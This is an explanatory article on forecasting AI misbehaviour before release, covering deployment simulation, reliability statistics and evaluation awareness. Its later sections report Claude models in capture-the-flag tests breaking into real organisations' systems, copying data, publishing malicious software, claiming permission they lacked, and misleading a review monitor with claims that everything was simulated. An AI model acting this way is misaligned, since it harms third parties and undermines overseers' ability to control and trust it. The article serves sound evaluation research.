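OpenAI's existing tests include difficult prompts, which are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with deployment simulation on categories of misbehavior whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). The cases come from the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

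Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model failed the extremism prompts at any release, so those prompts could not predict a change. With extremism excluded, deployment simulation is still more accurate, with 9 of 10 predictions correct compared with 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts.

The forecast rates were often close too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Across three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before would also produce a high correlation, because some kinds are more than a hundred times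 as common as others.

Williams and colleagues therefore tested their forecasts against that assumption. They had preregistered the test, which means they had publicly fixed its rules before they saw the results. For each category they calculated

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real responses they checked and K is the number that showed the misbehaviour. A lower score is better. Deployment simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the no-change assumption, so the test gave no support for an overall gain (p = 0.66).

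A few categories show how the forecasts could succeed or fail. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

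In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of about 21. It implied that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but the behaviour became three times as common. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit found it, so the method could also have given early warning.

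Deployment simulation did better where rates had changed a lot. Its error was smaller than that of the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

Williams and colleagues also had not finished their forecasts for GPT-5.4 when it was released. They registered a first version on 6 March 2026, then improved their simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They had not yet looked at the real rates, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit them.

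### Errors from the simulation and errors from changed traffic

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because users send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations from its own deployment. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for its misbehaviour rate on GPT-5.2's old conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its simulated rate on its own, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

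r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The left side is the forecast error. The first bracket is the error in environment fidelity, since the model and conversations are the same and only the simulation differs from the real service. The second bracket is the effect of changed traffic. If the simulation halved a rate and the change in traffic doubled it, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would be right by luck.

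Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate responses and the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since corrected it. If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but they did not test this on a new release in the study.

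### Can the model tell?

Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so Williams and colleagues checked whether simulated conversations looked like tests. They had GPT-5.2 continue conversations from its own deployment. A second copy then judged whether each conversation was real use or a test, and other monitors read the first copy's reasoning.

| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Traditional tests |
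|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests were often recognizable by their format, for example a request for a file named "solution.py". Some real users quiz ChatGPT or paste in their homework, which probably explains many of the real conversations that the judge mistook for tests.

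These figures are good evidence that replayed conversations look natural, but GPT-5.2 wrote both the earlier responses and the new one. Before a release, the new model has to continue a conversation that a different model began. The comparison did not test whether it would detect the change in style.

Ordinary interruptions can also lead a model to respond as if it might be in a test. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that models mention tests when a tool returns an error or when somebody has edited a file since the model last read it. Such errors and edits also happen in real use, so a simulation that left them out to seem less like a test would become less realistic.

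### Tools that must not really work

Researchers can discard a chatbot's response because it is only text, but an agent's response may include hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or send data elsewhere. If OpenAI gave an unreleased model live tools, the model could leak private information or damage a system during the test, causing the harm the test is meant to forecast. Researchers also often cannot recreate everything as it was at the time of the original conversation.

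Williams and colleagues instead had a language model make up the tools' results, as Li and colleagues did, but gave it much more to work from. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult:

- the original conversation, so that it could return the same result if the new model made the same tool call;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could safely run commands;
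- a database of tool calls and results from other conversations;
- some live services, which it could read but not change.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

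This shows that the results looked right to one judge, which was based on GPT-5.4, the same model that generated them. A simulated payment service might plausibly confirm a refund that the real one would block. Better evidence comes from a simulation of GPT-5.4's work as a coding agent, in which its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. OpenAI describes them as just about within the margin of error.

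Like a world model, the simulator also has trouble predicting the results of actions that nobody took. If the refund agent's predecessor never contacted the courier, the records contain no reply from the courier, and the simulator has to invent one.

### What old conversations cannot contain

Williams and colleagues caution that new abilities may lead people to use a model in ways that old conversations don't include. They add that world events, new tools and the season can also change the traffic. The forecasts stayed fairly accurate from one GPT-5 model to the next, but the researchers say this is no evidence that they would remain accurate after a sudden large change in what a model can do.

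The method also misses rare events. OpenAI says it cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Collecting more conversations helps only if they include the circumstances that would trigger the catastrophe. For these dangers, OpenAI still relies on tests designed to provoke failures.

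To decide whether a model has deceived someone, some of the graders often rely on the reasoning it wrote before answering. If future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, these graders may count fewer deceptions even if models deceive just as often.

The simulation also stops after one response. In early experiments, longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned misbehaviour that a grader can see in a single response. Testing the refund agent against a fraudster who learns from each refusal would require a longer simulation.

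Deployment simulation needs records of conversations from an earlier deployment. OpenAI could forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour because millions of people had already used its predecessors, but it had no such records when it released its first chatbot. A developer with no users of its own can use someone else's conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in about 64% of cases.

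The shop could try something similar by replaying old chats between customers and its human staff. That would be more realistic than inventing customers, but people may write differently when they know a machine will answer, and fraudsters may try tricks they would not try on a person. Old staff chats don't include this behavior, so the shop's first records of how customers treat its agent would have to come from real customers using it.

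## How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the shop does let real customers use its agent, and the first 1,000 refunds go through without a mistake. The agent may still fail sometimes. If it failed on average once in 5,000 refunds, it would have about an 82% chance of getting through the first 1,000 without a mistake. But a clean record limits how often the agent can plausibly fail, and the limit is easy to calculate.

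### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a failure in one trial, and assume that it is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot reject is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

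p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 refunds without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6 in 1,000.

A developer who checks one million conversations and finds no failures can put an upper bound of 3 per million on the failure rate. At 100 million public conversations a day, that bound allows up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 300. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean conversations, as many as the public has in three days. In general, lowering the bound to one failure takes three times as many clean tests as there will be uses.

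The rule also assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half of them, the bound doubles.

### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same calculation to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or 275 million miles, without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years.

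If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Road tests are much better at measuring common failures than rare ones. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars have no higher an injury rate.

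When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its *Safety Impact* page. About 51 million of those miles came in the last three months. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages and differences imply these approximate counts:

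| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 |

This is strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes on the roads where they operate. The company made the comparison itself, but its methods have passed peer review and other researchers can download the data. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

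Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock called for, yet it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. It drove most of these miles while carrying the public, so it could not have used the record to decide whether to open the service. Waymo says it bases that decision on a separate safety assessment before each release, and uses the crash record afterwards to check the assessment.

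### Aircraft software

Engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier with aircraft software. A common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

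*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

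They also considered whether engineers could fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing goes on because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. When a military-style command and control system was tested, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

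They also calculated what a clean record should lead someone to expect if that person starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

P(no failure for t more hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, a system has an even chance of another 1,000 clean hours and about a 1% chance of another 100,000. Greater confidence needs other grounds, such as a very simple design.

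A developer's past successes are weaker evidence that its next model will be safe than they may seem. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's last eight models were all safe, the ninth would have a 90% chance of being safe. Even that estimate assumes that the ninth is the same kind of product as the others.

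This doesn't mean very reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but the statistics for such products come from many copies in use. Strigini still accepted the argument in 2025. In a mailing-list message quoted by Derek Jones in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he said Kalra and Paddock were right about a developer whose *only* evidence of safety is the distance driven without an accident.

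### What simulation adds

Butler and Finelli noted that testing could be fast enough if a system receives inputs much less often in use than in testing. If it receives one input a day in use and testers can run one every tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They thought this was little help with flight software, which handles about ten inputs a second in use. The refund agent is a better candidate because it spends much of its time waiting for customers to reply, and a developer can run thousands of copies against simulated customers at once.

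But the rule of three then gives a bound on failures in the simulator. To say anything about real customers, the developer has to assume that real failures are at most k times as frequent as simulated ones. The bound becomes

p(real) ≤ 3k/n

With k = 10, ten million clean simulated refunds provide as much evidence as one million clean real ones. Simulation is the cheaper way to get that evidence if each simulated refund costs less than a tenth as much as a real one.

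It is hard to justify a value of k. Developers can compare simulated and real failure rates for common failures, but the ratio may differ for rare ones. In OpenAI's replay of old conversations, for instance, one kind of misbehaviour was about 21 times as common in real use as in the forecast. To measure k for a very rare failure, a developer would have to observe that failure several times in the real world, which the simulation was supposed to avoid.

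Clean simulated trials, however many, don't rule out a failure that the simulator can't produce. For the smart-home lights, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1.25% after 240 clean simulated trials. But 42 of the real trials failed, and another million simulated trials would not have revealed the problem.

### Testing dangerous cases more often

Most conversations in an ordinary test are easy, so they reveal little about rare failures. Importance sampling is a method of testing dangerous cases more often than they occur in use and then correcting for their extra share:

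estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over failed tests of (case's frequency in use / its frequency in the test)

Suppose one customer in 10,000 is a fraudster, and the agent wrongly pays 1% of fraudsters but makes no other mistakes. Its overall failure rate is one in a million, so the shop would need about 50 million conversations in an ordinary test to see 50 failures. If it makes half of its test customers fraudsters, it needs only 10,000 conversations, one five-thousandth as many. About 50 of the 5,000 conversations with fraudsters will end in a wrong payment. To correct for the extra fraudsters, the shop weights each failure by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so its estimate of the overall failure rate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million.

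This works only if the shop knows how common fraudsters are and is right that honest customers trigger no failures. If there are three times as many fraudsters at Christmas, the true failure rate will be three times the estimate. The test includes only about 5,000 honest customers, and by the rule of three, 5,000 clean conversations are consistent with up to 600 failures per million. The shop could therefore estimate one kind of failure precisely and miss another that is hundreds of times as common.

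Waymo has used simulation to concentrate on dangerous situations that are extremely rare in ordinary driving. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the reconstructions come from crashes that people had, so they can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

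### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model may give different answers to the same message. It might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so a message that looks harmless in a single trial can still be a near miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures that have not yet happened:

1. They collect a sample of messages, such as different attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
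2. For each message, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer will contain the harmful behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers or, for one specific answer, by calculating its probability directly.
3. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the number of messages.
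5. They extend the line to the number of messages expected in deployment and convert the score back into a probability.

The line has the form

score of the worst message among n = c + d × ln n

where c and d come from the fit. Suppose the worst message among 100 succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the worst among 1,000 succeeds once in 100. A line through these two points predicts a success rate of about 5% for the worst message among 10,000 and about 13% for the worst among 100,000. Statistical theory about extreme values gives some reason to expect a straight line, but only far enough into the tail, and a small sample may not reach that far.

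Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 messages to forecast the probability for the worst message among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the messages. Some forecasts were far off, since the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute errors were below 0.02.

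Those tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and checked them for useful instructions. They correctly predicted whether the worst message would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions when developers gave it different standing instructions. The forecasts for individual questions were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instruction in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most useful. A model may also act differently as an agent than it does when answering such questions.

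This method extracts much more information from a test than the rule of three does, because it takes into account how close each message came to causing a failure. But Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many messages as they tested, and they drew the test and deployment messages from the same source. They did not study people who change their messages in response to the model's answers. And if the agent fails only in a situation that the sample leaves out, the sample may contain no near misses to extrapolate from.

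### Combining simulated and real tests

Developers can also use a few real tests to correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose the shop processes 200 real refunds and repeats the same 200 cases in the mock shop. The agent succeeds in 84% of the real cases and 80% of the simulated copies. It also succeeds in 76% of 10,000 other simulated cases drawn from the same range of customers. The simulator is therefore about 4 percentage points too pessimistic, and the shop can estimate the real success rate as

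76% + (84% − 80%) = 80%

The estimate is lower than the 84% in the real tests because the 200 cases happened to be easier than usual.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies this idea to robots in a method called SureSim. Its statistical framework, prediction-powered inference, can give valid confidence intervals for the real success rate even if the simulator is biased. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses the related method of control variates, which adjusts the size of the correction:

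estimate = R − b × (S(paired) − S(all))

Here R is the average real result, S(paired) is the average simulated result on the same cases, S(all) is the average over all simulated cases, and b is a weight. Let ρ be the correlation between real and simulated results in individual cases. With the best choice of b and a very large number of simulated cases,

variance of the estimate = (1 − ρ²) × variance with the real tests alone

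If ρ = 0.9, the variance falls to 19% of its original value (1 − 0.81), so each real test is worth about five (1/0.19 ≈ 5.3). If ρ = 0.5, the variance falls only to 75%, and each real test is worth about one and a third.

*Sim2Val* reports tests of the method on driving and on four-legged robots. A more recent comparison shows that combining real and simulated tests does not always help. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), SureSim's estimates from 30 paired tests and 20 extra simulated ones were less accurate than a plain average of the real results. The paper suggests that there may have been too few tests and notes that the researchers did little to tune SureSim's settings. A weak correlation between real and simulated results can also make the combined estimate less accurate. If b is fixed at 1, as in the shop's calculation, and real and simulated results vary equally,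 the variance is multiplied by 2(1 − ρ), so the estimate is worse than one that ignores the simulator when ρ is below 0.5.

The formula needs a correlation across individual cases. Recent robot studies report correlations of around 0.9, but several of these compare the average scores of different policies, so the figures cannot simply be put into the formula. A simulator might rank eight policies correctly and still be poor at predicting which grasps will slip.

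This method also can't do much about very rare failures. If none of the shop's 200 real refunds went wrong, the real results don't vary, so there is no correlation to measure. The shop can estimate an 80% success rate with fewer real tests, but it can't tell a failure rate of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

### Why the figures are too optimistic for AI agents

The rule of three requires independent trials, but a developer may produce a million test conversations by rewording 1,000 basic cases 1,000 times each. If the agent passes either all versions of a case or none, the developer has effectively run only 1,000 trials, and the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. The correct bound probably lies between these figures, depending on how much the wording affects the agent's performance.

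Adding a second model to check the first may help less than their separate failure rates suggest. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same case once in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and reliability improved much less than independence would imply. Some inputs are hard for everybody, and two language models that learned from similar text may well share even more mistakes.

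The calculations also assume that the system does not change. Littlewood and Strigini warn that repairing one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. A cautious developer would therefore restart the count of clean trials after each update, which is hardly practical when new versions appear every few months. Waymo's 271 million miles cover many software releases, and the company says that dividing them by release would weaken the statistics. The total is good evidence about the service over time but weaker evidence about the version on the road today. An agent that keeps notes from earlier conversations can change even between updates.

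The way people use the system has to stay the same too. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers could not calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. If the shop lets the agent handle insurance claims, its clean record with refunds may be almost irrelevant.

The calculation doesn't hold against an adversary. Suppose one false story in a million would fool the agent. If fraudsters chose stories at random, the shop might never notice the flaw. But a fraudster can write a program that tries a million different stories, which gives him a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. He can then reuse it and sell it to others. A million clean conversations with ordinary customers therefore put no limit on how often fraudsters will fool the agent.

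## Systems that recognise a test, or take the real world for one

An AI agent may behave differently depending on whether it judges its circumstances to be real. The rule of three, however, assumes that the agent fails as often in a test as it would in the same circumstances in use. A similar assumption is safe for a bridge, which carries a test load of lorries exactly as it will later carry the same lorries in traffic.

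Suppose the refund agent fails at a rate a in cases it treats as tests, and at a rate b in cases it treats as real. It treats a share t of the cases in the mock shop as tests, and wrongly does the same with a share r of the real customers. Then

failure rate in testing = t·a + (1 − t)·b

failure rate in use = r·a + (1 − r)·b

failure rate in use − failure rate in testing = (t − r) × (b − a)

The test misleads only if the agent can to some extent tell the mock shop from the real one and behaves differently depending on which it thinks it is in. For example, an agent might fail 0.1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 1% of the time when it thinks the shop is real. If it recognises 90% of tests as tests and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, it fails in 0.19% of tests and 0.96% of real cases, about five times as often.

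An agent could also be careful with customers it believes are real and careless with those it believes are simulated, which makes a larger than b. It would then do worse in tests than in the shop. The danger would come from r, the share of real customers it mistakes for simulated ones. In 2026 some AI models made this kind of mistake during security tests and attacked real organisations.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

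Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or belief, that somebody is testing it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage research on AI safety. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, while another language model played the user and made up the tools' results. The researchers checked for evaluation awareness by looking for remarks about tests in what the models wrote and by asking the models directly.

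The researchers counted spontaneous remarks by having a language model search the assistant's reasoning and answers for any mention of a test, and people reviewed what it flagged. They measured the assistant's ability to recognise a test by showing it two records and asking which came from a test. They also asked it at the end of a task whether that task had been a test.

A developer who counts only spontaneous remarks can misjudge which model is better at spotting a test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, while a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 17.1%. But when the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling the sabotage tests from real use, by two or three percentage points on some kinds of task.

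A model's remark that it might be in a test is also weak evidence that it believes so. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised the possibility, did the task anyway and later reasoned confidently as if everything were real. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but that is little evidence that it never suspected one, because the researchers could not read its reasoning.

The test procedure can also hide a model's awareness that it is being tested. When the tested model became suspicious, the language model running the test could go back and try another approach, so the final version of a conversation tended to contain less suspicion than earlier attempts. Souly and colleagues therefore reported figures for all attempts as well as the last one.

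A model's awareness that it is being tested can also change during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. A low rate measured early in training may therefore be out of date by the time the model is released.

### Clues from the environment and clues from the task

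A model might suspect a test because the environment is unconvincing, for instance when a simulated user doesn't behave like a person. It might also suspect one because of the task itself, however realistic the environment is. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a language model summarise the tasks in them, and ran the same tasks in their simulated environment. Since the tasks were the same, a model that could tell the simulated records from the real ones would have to be using clues from the environment.

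Most models did worse at this than the 50% that guessing would give. The best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The researchers had built their environment by studying how the real coding agent works. Sonnet 4.5 judged records from this environment less test-like 74% of the time when comparing them with records from the standard version of the same testing tool.

Models could still recognise the sabotage tests in this improved environment. Their explanations often noted that the situations were more sensitive, and the stakes higher, than in the staff's everyday coding. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter account of the work, concludes that the new environment mostly dealt with the first kind of clue but that clues from the task remain.

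Better simulation may not stop models from suspecting a test. Developers want to know how a model would behave when it could do great harm, but few people yet give models work with that much at stake, so a well-informed model that is given such work has reason to suspect a test. OpenAI's replayed conversations looked about as natural to a model as real use did, but they can contain only tasks that users have already set.

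Souly and colleagues point out that a test can still represent real use when the task itself makes the model suspicious. If a real request to work on the same sensitive research would make the model equally suspicious, t and r are equal for that task. This is a good defence where it holds, but nobody can check whether it holds until models do such work outside tests.

None of the four models sabotaged the research. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but every case that people reviewed was a false alarm. This is some evidence that these models had no general tendency to sabotage, but a model that would sabotage only when confident it wouldn't be caught could also have passed. To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change what the model has reason to believe and keep everything else the same, and some of the best experiments of this kind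 resulted from accidents.

### Real organisations mistaken for part of a test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records for similar cases and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

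All three happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic had also left off the filters that normally block hacking, as testers usually do when measuring a model's full ability.

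The first search missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents involve seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

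| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, tried eight times to give up, then broke into another organisation's machine | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and in one run copied user data and deleted an account | A real company that was part of the exercise | It lost access, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
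| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | A simulation | It ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | A simulation, until it recognised a real company | It stopped of its own accord |

Other developers' models can make the same mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI models broke into a real website that shared the fictional company's name, also during an Irregular test in which internet access was open by mistake.

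### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. On this account, people had told the models something false, which the models had arguably been reasonable to believe. The company was also cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

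By the end of August, Anthropic had added two failures in the models themselves (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). One was motivated reasoning, later called "biased reasoning", in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

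Considerable evidence counts against Mythos 5's stated belief that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described its surroundings as real in only about 1% of its steps, called them simulated in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest.

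The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share had fallen to about 15% well before the model carried out the plan and was near zero when it published the software, although the model had found nothing in the meantime that should have reassured it.

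It also answered differently depending on who it was told would read its answers. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of these cases.

Besides reading what the model wrote, Anthropic used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model referred to a simulation, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. Some of the tool's output is made up, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. It remains unclear whether the model was honestly mistaken, had talked itself into a convenient belief, or had no settled belief at all.

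Mythos 5's stated belief that nothing was real, whether or not the model held it, misled an automated system that Anthropic uses to review its agents' work. The system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half of them when the researchers hid that reasoning.

The encouraging case from July also looks weaker now. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run from the moment it had recognised a real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Its original decision to stop may therefore have been luck.

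Opus 4.7 showed a different problem, which is that an agent can identify its surroundings as real and still treat the people in them as part of a game. In 89% of its answers it said that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it had permission to attack. When asked who had given permission, it always admitted that it had none. Extra evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

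### Does the belief change the behaviour?

These replays test how a model's belief about whether its situation is real affects its behaviour. The researchers cut off a record at a chosen point, edit what the model has just read or written, and let the model continue from there many times. If the versions differ only in their evidence about whether the situation is real, that evidence probably caused any consistent change in behaviour.

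Hints that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 said far more than what it did. Adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When told outright that the system was live on the public internet, however, the model never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

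The internal research model responded more to evidence about whether the situation was real. It backed off 5.5% of the time when given the real company's details, but never when the researchers replaced them with obviously fictional ones. When they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, it backed off every time.

The timing of a warning also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder for Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The company calls this momentum, because a few steps of the model's own activity could outweigh an instruction that it followed in other replays.

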